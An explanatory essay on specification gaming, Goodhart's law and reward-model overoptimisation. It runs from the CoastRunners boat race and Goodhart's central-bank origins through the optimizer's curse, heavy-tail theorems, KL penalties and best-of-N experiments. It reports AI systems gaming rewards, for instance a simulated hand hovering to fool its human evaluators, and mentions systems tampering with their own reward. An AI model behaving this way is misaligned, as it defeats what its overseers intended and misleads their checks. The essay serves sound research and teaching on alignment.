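# Optimising imperfect proxies: how meeting the letter of an instruction can defeat its purpose

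## Goals, proxies and literal instructions

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a task without achieving the intended outcome. It occurs in artificial intelligence, when software learns from a score (the best-known case is a boat race), and in organisations that manage by targets. In both settings, someone wants a result that is hard to measure or write down, so they set a measurable substitute, and the substitute improves while the result does not.

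In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post for the AI company OpenAI, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that OpenAI's researchers had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The program steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass to when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than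 a boat could reach by completing the course in the normal way.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the course has twenty targets worth ten points each. A boat that races properly collects at most 200 points before the race ends. Three targets that keep reappearing yield 30 points per circuit, so the circling boat is ahead after seven circuits, and its lead grows for as long as it can keep circling. Collisions and fire don't reduce its score unless the rules deduct points for them.

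### The basic terms

The *true goal* is what the person or designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. In CoastRunners, it was a boat that races well. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that a process optimises instead. *Case Study* (Broadview Press, 2025), a textbook exercise on the race, describes OpenAI's researchers as "effectively treating the score as a proxy for winning". The *specification* is the literal statement of the task that the system receives, which may be a reward function, a suite of software tests, a metric or a written instruction. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for high proxy scores. One can measure it by the number of candidates the process tries or by how far its behaviour has moved from where it started.

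*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts the same ideas into symbols. Let *s* be a possible state of affairs, G(*s*) its value by the true goal and M(*s*) its value on the proxy. The person in charge, called the regulator, knows too little about G to act on it directly, so the regulator picks a threshold *c* and admits only the states for which M(*s*) ≥ *c*. Raising *c* increases the pressure. A low threshold screens out boats that hardly move. A very high one leaves only the states with the most extreme scores. Whether those are also good depends on how M and G are related at the top of the range, where the regulator has usually seen the fewest examples.

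Most of the software cases come from *reinforcement learning*, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the reward. The program's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*, and the policy that training or selection starts from is the *base policy*.

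Nobody can write a reward function for "a helpful answer" or "a graceful backflip". Instead, developers often ask people to judge outputs, for example by choosing the better of two, and then train a neural network to predict those judgements. This network, called a *reward model*, provides the reward. It is still a proxy, because it stands in for human judgements, which themselves stand in for what people would want if they could see everything that mattered.

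*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy P and a base policy Q, it is the sum, over all possible outputs *x*, of P(*x*) × log[P(*x*)/Q(*x*)]. Suppose a system at first answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If training moves it to 90 percent "yes", the divergence from the base policy is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. At 99 percent it is about 0.64, and if nothing has changed it is zero. Because KL divergence does not measure whether the change was an improvement, researchers plot true value against it. As optimisation pressure on an imperfect proxy grows, the true value may rise and then fall. Optimisation past that turning point is called *overoptimisation*.

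The definition of specification gaming at the head of this section is the usual one. It comes from *Specification gaming*, a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Their everyday example is a student who earns a good mark on homework by copying another student. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming in which the specification is a reward or a score. Formal definitions of reward hacking also require that performance on the true goal falls as the proxy rises.

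Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. An engineer testing whether an algorithm can maximise a score has no reason to mind if it finds a loophole, since this is a sign that the algorithm works. The same behaviour is a failure for someone who needs the task done. They compare this with Move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Human experts had not expected the move, and it proved pivotal. The surprise was welcome because the specification, winning the game, was also what everybody wanted. They concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum and that no objective test separates the ingenious ones from the degenerate ones. The difference depends on what somebody intended, which an observer cannot determine from the behaviour alone.

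### From Midas to Goodhart

The idea that a request can be met literally and still defeat its purpose is far older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food and drink turned to gold too. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, recalled a similar story in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives that sum from a factory as consolation for his son's death in its machinery. Magic in such tales grants wishes literally, and Wiener thought that automatic machinery would follow instructions in the same way. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game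 could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

Wiener's often-repeated warning applies to machines that people cannot effectively interrupt because they act too fast and irrevocably. People who use such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Someone can correct a wrong purpose in a slow machine, but Wiener doubted that this would remain the normal case. Draughts-playing programs of the time could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, using tactics that the programmers had not foreseen.

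In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each chose the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* that the oil shock and other upheavals would have explained some decline, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, and by his own account he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

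The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. It covers measures in general and admits no exceptions, whereas Goodhart's sentence describes a tendency in a statistical relationship that economists had estimated from past data before anyone used it for control. Taken literally, Strathern's version is too strong. Clark and Amodei observe, just after describing the burning boat, that optimising an easily measured proxy often works well, and modest optimisation of a decent proxy usually does some good. The defensible reading is that a measure *tends* to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. How soon and how badly this happens depends on the mechanism and on how strongly people optimise the measure.

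The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant note. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's sentence does not include the second effect. A central bank whose target has stopped predicting inflation has lost a source of information. Campbell thought that teaching to a test makes the scores a poor guide to general attainment and also makes the teaching worse.

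These remarks about banks and schools also apply to machine learning because, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) state in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, deep learning is by definition a process in which a measure is the target. A central bank can treat its target as one consideration among several, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the program only towards the measure. The problem returns when developers compare finished systems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that a benchmark is informative only while performance on it corresponds to the underlying ability. That link weakens when training data include the test items, when developers report results selectively, or when they tune a system to its raters' tastes.

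### Four mechanisms

By the time Manheim and Garrabrant wrote, "Goodhart's law" had become a name for several different things. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four kinds:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy, so the winners are predictably less good than they look.
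- **Extremal:** selection pushes the world into an unusual region, where the relationship that held in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the regulator intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and thereby breaks the causal link that made the proxy informative.
- **Adversarial:** other people or systems, with goals of their own, respond to the regulator's choice of measure in ways that spoil it.

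The regressional and extremal effects can arise merely from selecting among existing possibilities. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The causal effect requires somebody to change the system, and the adversarial effect requires a second party. Real failures often mix these effects, so the taxonomy is a list of possible causes to check for. The boat race fits the extremal description best, assuming that high scores and good racing usually go together when people play the game in the ordinary way. The lagoon lay outside that range of play. One could also call the case adversarial, because the training process gave a second agent the score as its goal and the agent then exploited it.

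### What the collected cases are evidence for

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. She merged several existing collections and invited the public to submit more examples. The list grew from about 30 entries to around 60 by April 2020.

Krakovna and colleagues draw on it to show how varied the loopholes are. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. In a third case, where human evaluators supplied the feedback, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover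 between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluators like a grasp. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that, outside sealed simulations, a system might alter whatever computes or embodies its reward.

The same pattern appears beyond reinforcement learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) cites the boat race alongside an electronic circuit, produced by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. It also cites universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

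A collection like Krakovna's is good evidence that the failure recurs across tasks, algorithms and kinds of feedback. It also suggests that people are generally bad at anticipating loopholes, because competent teams working on unrelated problems missed dozens that look obvious afterwards. This is a reason to doubt the common reaction to any single case, that the designer should have just closed the loophole.

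The list does not show how often specification gaming happens. Contributors submit cases because they are striking or funny, and Krakovna includes only clear hacks, not merely poor results. Nobody has recorded the thousands of training runs in which a program did roughly what its designers wanted, so the cases cannot be used to calculate a rate. The list's growth from 30 to 60 entries reflects wider awareness of it as much as anything that happened in laboratories. Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour common, and they may well be right, but establishing this would require a count of every attempt at a fixed set of tasks.

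A weak algorithm given a slightly faulty specification may never find the intricate solution that exploits the fault, in which case it will do something close to what the designer intended. A stronger algorithm given the same specification may find the exploit, so accurate specifications matter more as algorithms improve.

### Incompetence and wrongly learned goals

Disappointing results can have causes other than specification gaming. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that helps tell these causes apart. An agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an "expert" bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to do well by following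 it.

When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down after training, it became incompetent, getting stuck near the edge of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past the obstacles and followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next. It did not change course even though it could observe its reward falling. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the competent agent did worse than an incompetent one would have.

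Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It occurs when a system in a new situation keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or desire anything. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent never gained reward for a wrong order. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same actions as long as the partner was an expert. In general, two different parameter settings of a neural network can do equally well on all the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and partly on chance.

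The score helps to tell the cases apart. The CoastRunners agent disappointed its designers despite an excellent score, which suggests the fault lay in the specification. The agent behind the anti-expert also disappointed its designers, but it moved skilfully while scoring terribly, which suggests the fault lay in what it had learned. The agent with the inverted view had neither a good score nor any visible skill.

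The remedies therefore differ. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but earned no reward. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent kept collecting shields in longer episodes even when the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without changing the reward. In CoastRunners, more training could only have made the boat better at circling, because the reward itself needed fixing.

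The boundary is less firm than these examples suggest. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment. By that definition, a training world in which the partner is always an expert is a faulty specification, and the agent that follows the anti-expert is exploiting the fault. The distinction holds if "specification" means only the reward, but even then it can be hard to apply to a language model, because instructions, examples and human ratings all help define its task.

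## How choosing the top score favours options the proxy overrates

Even when a measure is right on average and nobody is gaming it, the option with the highest score tends to be one that the measure overrates. This is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. If the proxy score M is the true value G plus an error X (M = G + X), an option can reach the top because G is high, X is high, or both. A positive error helps an option win and a negative one hurts its chances, so the winner's error is positive on average, even if the errors across all the options average zero.

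Economists call this effect in auctions the *winner's curse*. Arbital's web article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus random noise. Each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, but the winner probably bid too much.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen alternative is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest illustration, three alternatives are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85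 on average.

Real differences between the alternatives reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures affected by a simulation error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. A decision-maker can therefore choose well and still be disappointed, because disappointment measures only how far the estimate exceeded the result.

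The curse does more harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's example has five actions worth $10 each, with estimates that typically err by $2, and five actions worth −$20 each, with estimates that typically err by $100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate means choosing a bad one about nine times in ten.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian statistics before comparing them. Suppose options of some kind have true values with an average of zero and a variance of one. One option has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and another has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. The best guess at the first option's true value is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. For the second it is 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6, so the ranking reverses. According to Arbital, however, this works only if the assumed average and variances are right. A wide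 enough search will tend to find options for which they are badly wrong.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

The adjustment in that example is the standard formula for normally distributed values and errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use it as their model of regressional Goodhart. If G and X are independent, normal and average zero, then

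expected G, given a proxy score of *m* = *m* × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(X)].

The expected true value is the proxy score times the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true value. To see why, suppose the true value G has a variance of 3 and the error X has a variance of 1. G can then be treated as the sum of three independent normal pieces, each with the same distribution as X. This makes the proxy a sum of four interchangeable pieces. On average, each contributes a quarter of any given score, so the three that make up G contribute three quarters.

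Suppose a selector picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, and G and X each have a variance of one. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The proxy's variance is two, so its standard deviation is √2 and the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Half of the proxy's variance comes from true value, so the winner's true value averages half the score, or about 2.3.

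Anyone who takes the score at face value gets half of what they expected. They still do far better than with a random pick, which would average zero, and they get about 70 percent of the 3.24 they would have got with a perfect measure. Even if the error had four times the variance of the true value, the winner's true value would average about 1.45.

In this model, searching through more candidates also keeps raising the winner's true value. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages 3.85, according to DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*. If true value and error have equal variances, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.7. The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows by the same amount.

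The proxy does become less useful for choosing among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that in the normal case the correlation between goal and proxy among the top scorers falls to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. This happens because the top scores bunch together while their errors vary as much as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising while the correlation fades.

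If independent normal errors were the only problem, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues found that true performance eventually fell in their reward-model experiments, so at least one of these assumptions must fail there or another mechanism must be involved.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part containing its extreme values. In a light tail, probability falls quickly as values become more extreme. For example, a normal variable that is more than four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being more than five above it. In a heavy tail, probability falls slowly enough that a value known to be extreme has a good chance of being much more extreme. If an error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³, then an error above 4 has about a 50 percent chance of being above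 5, and an error above 400 has the same chance of being above 500. Formally, a tail is heavy if its probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve.

This changes what we can infer from a high score. Suppose true value is standard normal, and compare an excellent option, with G = 2, to an average one, with G = 0. To score above 10, the excellent option needs an error above 8 and the average option needs one above 10. If the error is also standard normal, the excellent option is some 80 million times as likely to score that high, so such a score is strong evidence of quality. With the heavy-tailed error, it is only about twice as likely. To score above 100, the two options need errors above 98 and 100, and the excellent option is only 6 percent more likely to succeed. Nearly every option that scores above 100 does so because of a huge error. Since good options are hardly more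 likely than others to score that high, those that do have true values much like those of options in general.

True value therefore rises at first as selection tightens, then falls back towards the average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains this by looking at the most likely way to reach a high score, which is a moderate amount of both value and error when both are light-tailed, but a very large amount of one when both are heavy-tailed. If value and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the top score is equally likely to come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If error has the heavier tail, the top score almost always comes from error.

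### The tail theorems

Thomas and Kwa announced the general result, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, published it with proofs. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they model optimisation as a threshold on the proxy score, which they raise without limit. The result assumes the following:

- Value and error are independent, and the average true value is finite.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one huge error nearly always accounts for it.
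- The tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor proportional to the threshold.

Under these assumptions, the expected true value of the surviving options returns to the average for all options. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also proved that, conversely, if the error is independent of true value, its tail is lighter than exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

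"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieved nothing. If value and error are independent, selection can't make the expected true value lower than that of a random pick, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume independence in most of their theorems, but they study the correlation between goal and measure among the top fraction of options. They take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and vary the error. With an exponential error, the expected goal reaches a plateau, after which further selection neither helps nor hurts. They call this *weak* Goodhart. With a power-law error, where the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks like a power of *x*, the expected goal rises and then drops sharply back to its unselected average, and the correlation among the top scorers turns negative. This is *strong*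 Goodhart, since hard selection gives worse results than moderate selection. If the goal also follows a power law and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the error's, the measure tracks the goal very well among the top scorers.

They draw a rough rule from the power-law case. If the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.99, one shouldn't select more strictly than the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumed distributions. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only when the selected fraction is around one in four million.

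Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, applied the same reasoning to *best-of-N* selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. They assumed that true value has an upper limit and that the error in the score is independent. Under these assumptions, as N grows, true value climbs to its maximum if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if the tails are heavier. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, true value clearly declined with the heaviest-tailed errors at every level of correlation they tried. It didn't decline with a milder heavy-tailed error, although the theory implies that it eventually must. So even if true value rises throughout a test, it may fall at larger N.

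### What is proved about KL penalties

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy. They hope that keeping the policy close to the base policy will limit how much it can exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that a small divergence doesn't guarantee this if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy. For any reward level and any nonzero divergence, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that divergence. This result doesn't assume that the proxy's error and true value are independent. If true value has a light tail, such a policy can do no better on true value than the base policy as the divergence approaches zero.

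Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose that under the base policy the reward exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, so that it exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ outputs, and that a new policy produces such outputs once in 100,000. The average reward rises by at least 10, because 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, compared with 0.37 for the move from 50 to 90 percent "yes" answers in the earlier example. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−*x*) of exceeding *x*, the same change in behaviour would have a divergence of about 10.

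The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too. They also proved that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Best-of-N selection can't concentrate on rare outputs as easily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the proxy reward from best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but not power laws. This limits how high the proxy reward can get, but it does not show that the selected answers are good.

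### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

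They then used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward with little KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the measurements concern the tail of the proxy, not the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed proxy good evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would be hidden only if a heavy tail in the true reward cancelled it.

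Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt, and could check whether each answer was correct. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers scored in the top eighth were worse than average. All six involved the same programming task. On that task, the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one picked at random. A model's ordinary accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones predicted the failures well, but the spread of scores in the tail did not help predict them.

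### When error depends on value

If value and error are independent, choosing the top score cannot do worse than random selection. In the failing cases it did, so the errors must have depended on whether the programs were correct. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence caused the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models Kwa's team examined had light tails.

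Their own example shows that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough. True value is standard normal. The measure is perfect for outstanding and terrible options, but for options within one standard deviation of the average it has a normal error with a standard deviation of two. To score above 10, an average option needs an error five standard deviations out, while an outstanding one needs a true value ten standard deviations out. Nearly every winner is therefore an ordinary option that got lucky, and its true value can't exceed one. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as zero. It is in fact one, because the score still favours the best of the ordinary options.)

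Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same situation for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few candidates the averages matter most, and selection helps. With many candidates the spread matters most, and the success rate eventually falls to zero. The change comes at roughly

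N = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If right answers average one point higher, this gives about 7 candidates when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the decline.

Gui and colleagues proved that when a proxy's errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of true value, best-of-N converges on options at that level as N grows. If the errors vary most among the worst options, it converges on the worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail grows heavier as true value falls. As selection tightens, the expected true value of the chosen option then falls without limit.

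Dependence between goal and error can also help the selector. Majka and El-Mhamdi extended the normal formula to errors correlated with the goal. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, the goal's share of a high score is (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the share is 0.8 if goal and error are independent. It falls to about 0.71 if *c* = 1, when good options tend to be overrated, and rises to 1 if *c* = −1, when they tend to be underrated.

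Whether a proxy's errors grow with an option's true value depends on the task. Thomas and Kwa expect ambitious plans to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, so the options with the most extreme values would also have the largest errors. Formal mathematical proofs are an exception, because a computer can check them however ingenious they are.

### Goodhart's curse

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. In the argument set out on Arbital, people try to convey their values to a powerful AI, but it ends up with a scoring rule that matches those values in most cases, not all. The AI then searches a vast range of possible outcomes for the highest score. Outcomes that the rule overrates are especially common among the highest scores, so the AI tends to choose one of them. This can happen without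 malice, simply because the AI seeks high scores. A more capable AI searches more outcomes and finds smaller flaws in the rule, so the problem grows with the AI's power.

The optimizer's curse supports the argument's claim that the chosen outcome will probably be overrated, but it doesn't follow that the outcome will be bad. In the normal example, the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates was overrated by 2.3 standard deviations and was still, on average, about as good as the top 1 percent. Arbital acknowledges a normal case of this kind, which it credits to Scott Garrabrant, and concedes that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse.

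The tail theorems supply a good part of those conditions. The errors must be large enough to dominate, either because their tail is heavier than that of true value or because they are largest where true value is low. The search must also include enough candidates to reach them. Gui and colleagues quantify this second condition for a proxy that is sound except in the top 0.1 percent of its scores. The flaw can change the expected true value by at most 1 percent of its possible range with 10 candidates, but by up to 63 percent with 1,000. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a flaw may be harmless under weak optimisation and ruinous under strong optimisation. It also means that tests with few candidates can miss such a flaw.

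Nobody knows whether the first condition would hold for a powerful AI, because nobody has measured how the errors in a formal definition of human values are distributed. There is little reason to expect those errors to be independent of the values. Arbital's example is an AI that maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but filling the available space with microscopic smiling faces would produce vastly more, even though those faces would contain almost no happiness.

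## How stronger optimisation leaves the range where the proxy worked

People usually check a proxy on ordinary cases before they rely on it. For example, a developer may compare a reward model's scores with human judgements of a language model's usual answers. Close agreement is good evidence that the scores are reliable for answers of that kind. But strong optimisation searches for the highest scores available, which often belong to cases unlike any in the check. This causes the extremal effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's list.

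*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed virtual creatures by copying and mutating the best performers. Karl Sims, a pioneer of the method, bred creatures to swim fast in a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps. For ordinary movement, the calculation was accurate enough that simulated speed was a fair proxy for swimming ability. But its errors built up when body parts moved very quickly. Under selection for speed, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

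Reward models can fail in the same way. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison people made. A reward model trained on those comparisons may learn that longer is always better, which is true throughout its training data. A policy optimised against it will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where more text helps. Gao and colleagues, who give this example, had seen optimised language models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

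Errors of this kind persist when the measurement is repeated. A reward model that overrates very long answers will overrate them every time, whereas a second measurement would probably expose an option that won because of random noise, as in the optimizer's curse.

### An example with three possible outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A language model has three possible outputs for a certain prompt:

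| Output | Chance under the base policy | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent a spurious feature, which output C has a lot of. A and B make up nearly all of the base policy's outputs, and the proxy ranks them correctly, so its correlation with true quality across those outputs is high, at about 0.88. A developer who read twenty outputs would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing C.

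Now suppose the system uses best-of-*n* selection, with the proxy reward as the score. C wins whenever it appears at all, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if all *n* outputs are B, with probability 0.49ⁿ. In every other case A wins. The average true quality of the winner is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| Candidates (*n*) | Chance that C wins | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
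|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

True quality rises and then falls because most of the benefit of selection comes from the first few candidates, while the harm builds up slowly. The last term in the formula is the loss from settling for B. It roughly halves with each extra candidate and is almost zero by the fifth. The middle term shrinks by only 2 percent per candidate, as C gradually becomes more likely to appear. Quality peaks at four candidates, and from nineteen onwards it is lower than if the system had returned its first output without selection. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so someone tracking only the proxy would not notice the decline.

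Gans's own calculation uses training with a KL penalty instead of best-of-*n*. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Average quality is about 0.86 when λ is 0.03 and about 0.55 when λ is 0.005. As λ approaches zero, the policy produces only C. Every score in the example lies between 0 and 1, so heavy-tailed error does not contribute to the decline.

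### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Testing whether real reward models behave like this would require reliable human judgements at many levels of optimisation, which would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

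Gao's team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

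Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let the base policy's average gold score be zero. Then

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*).

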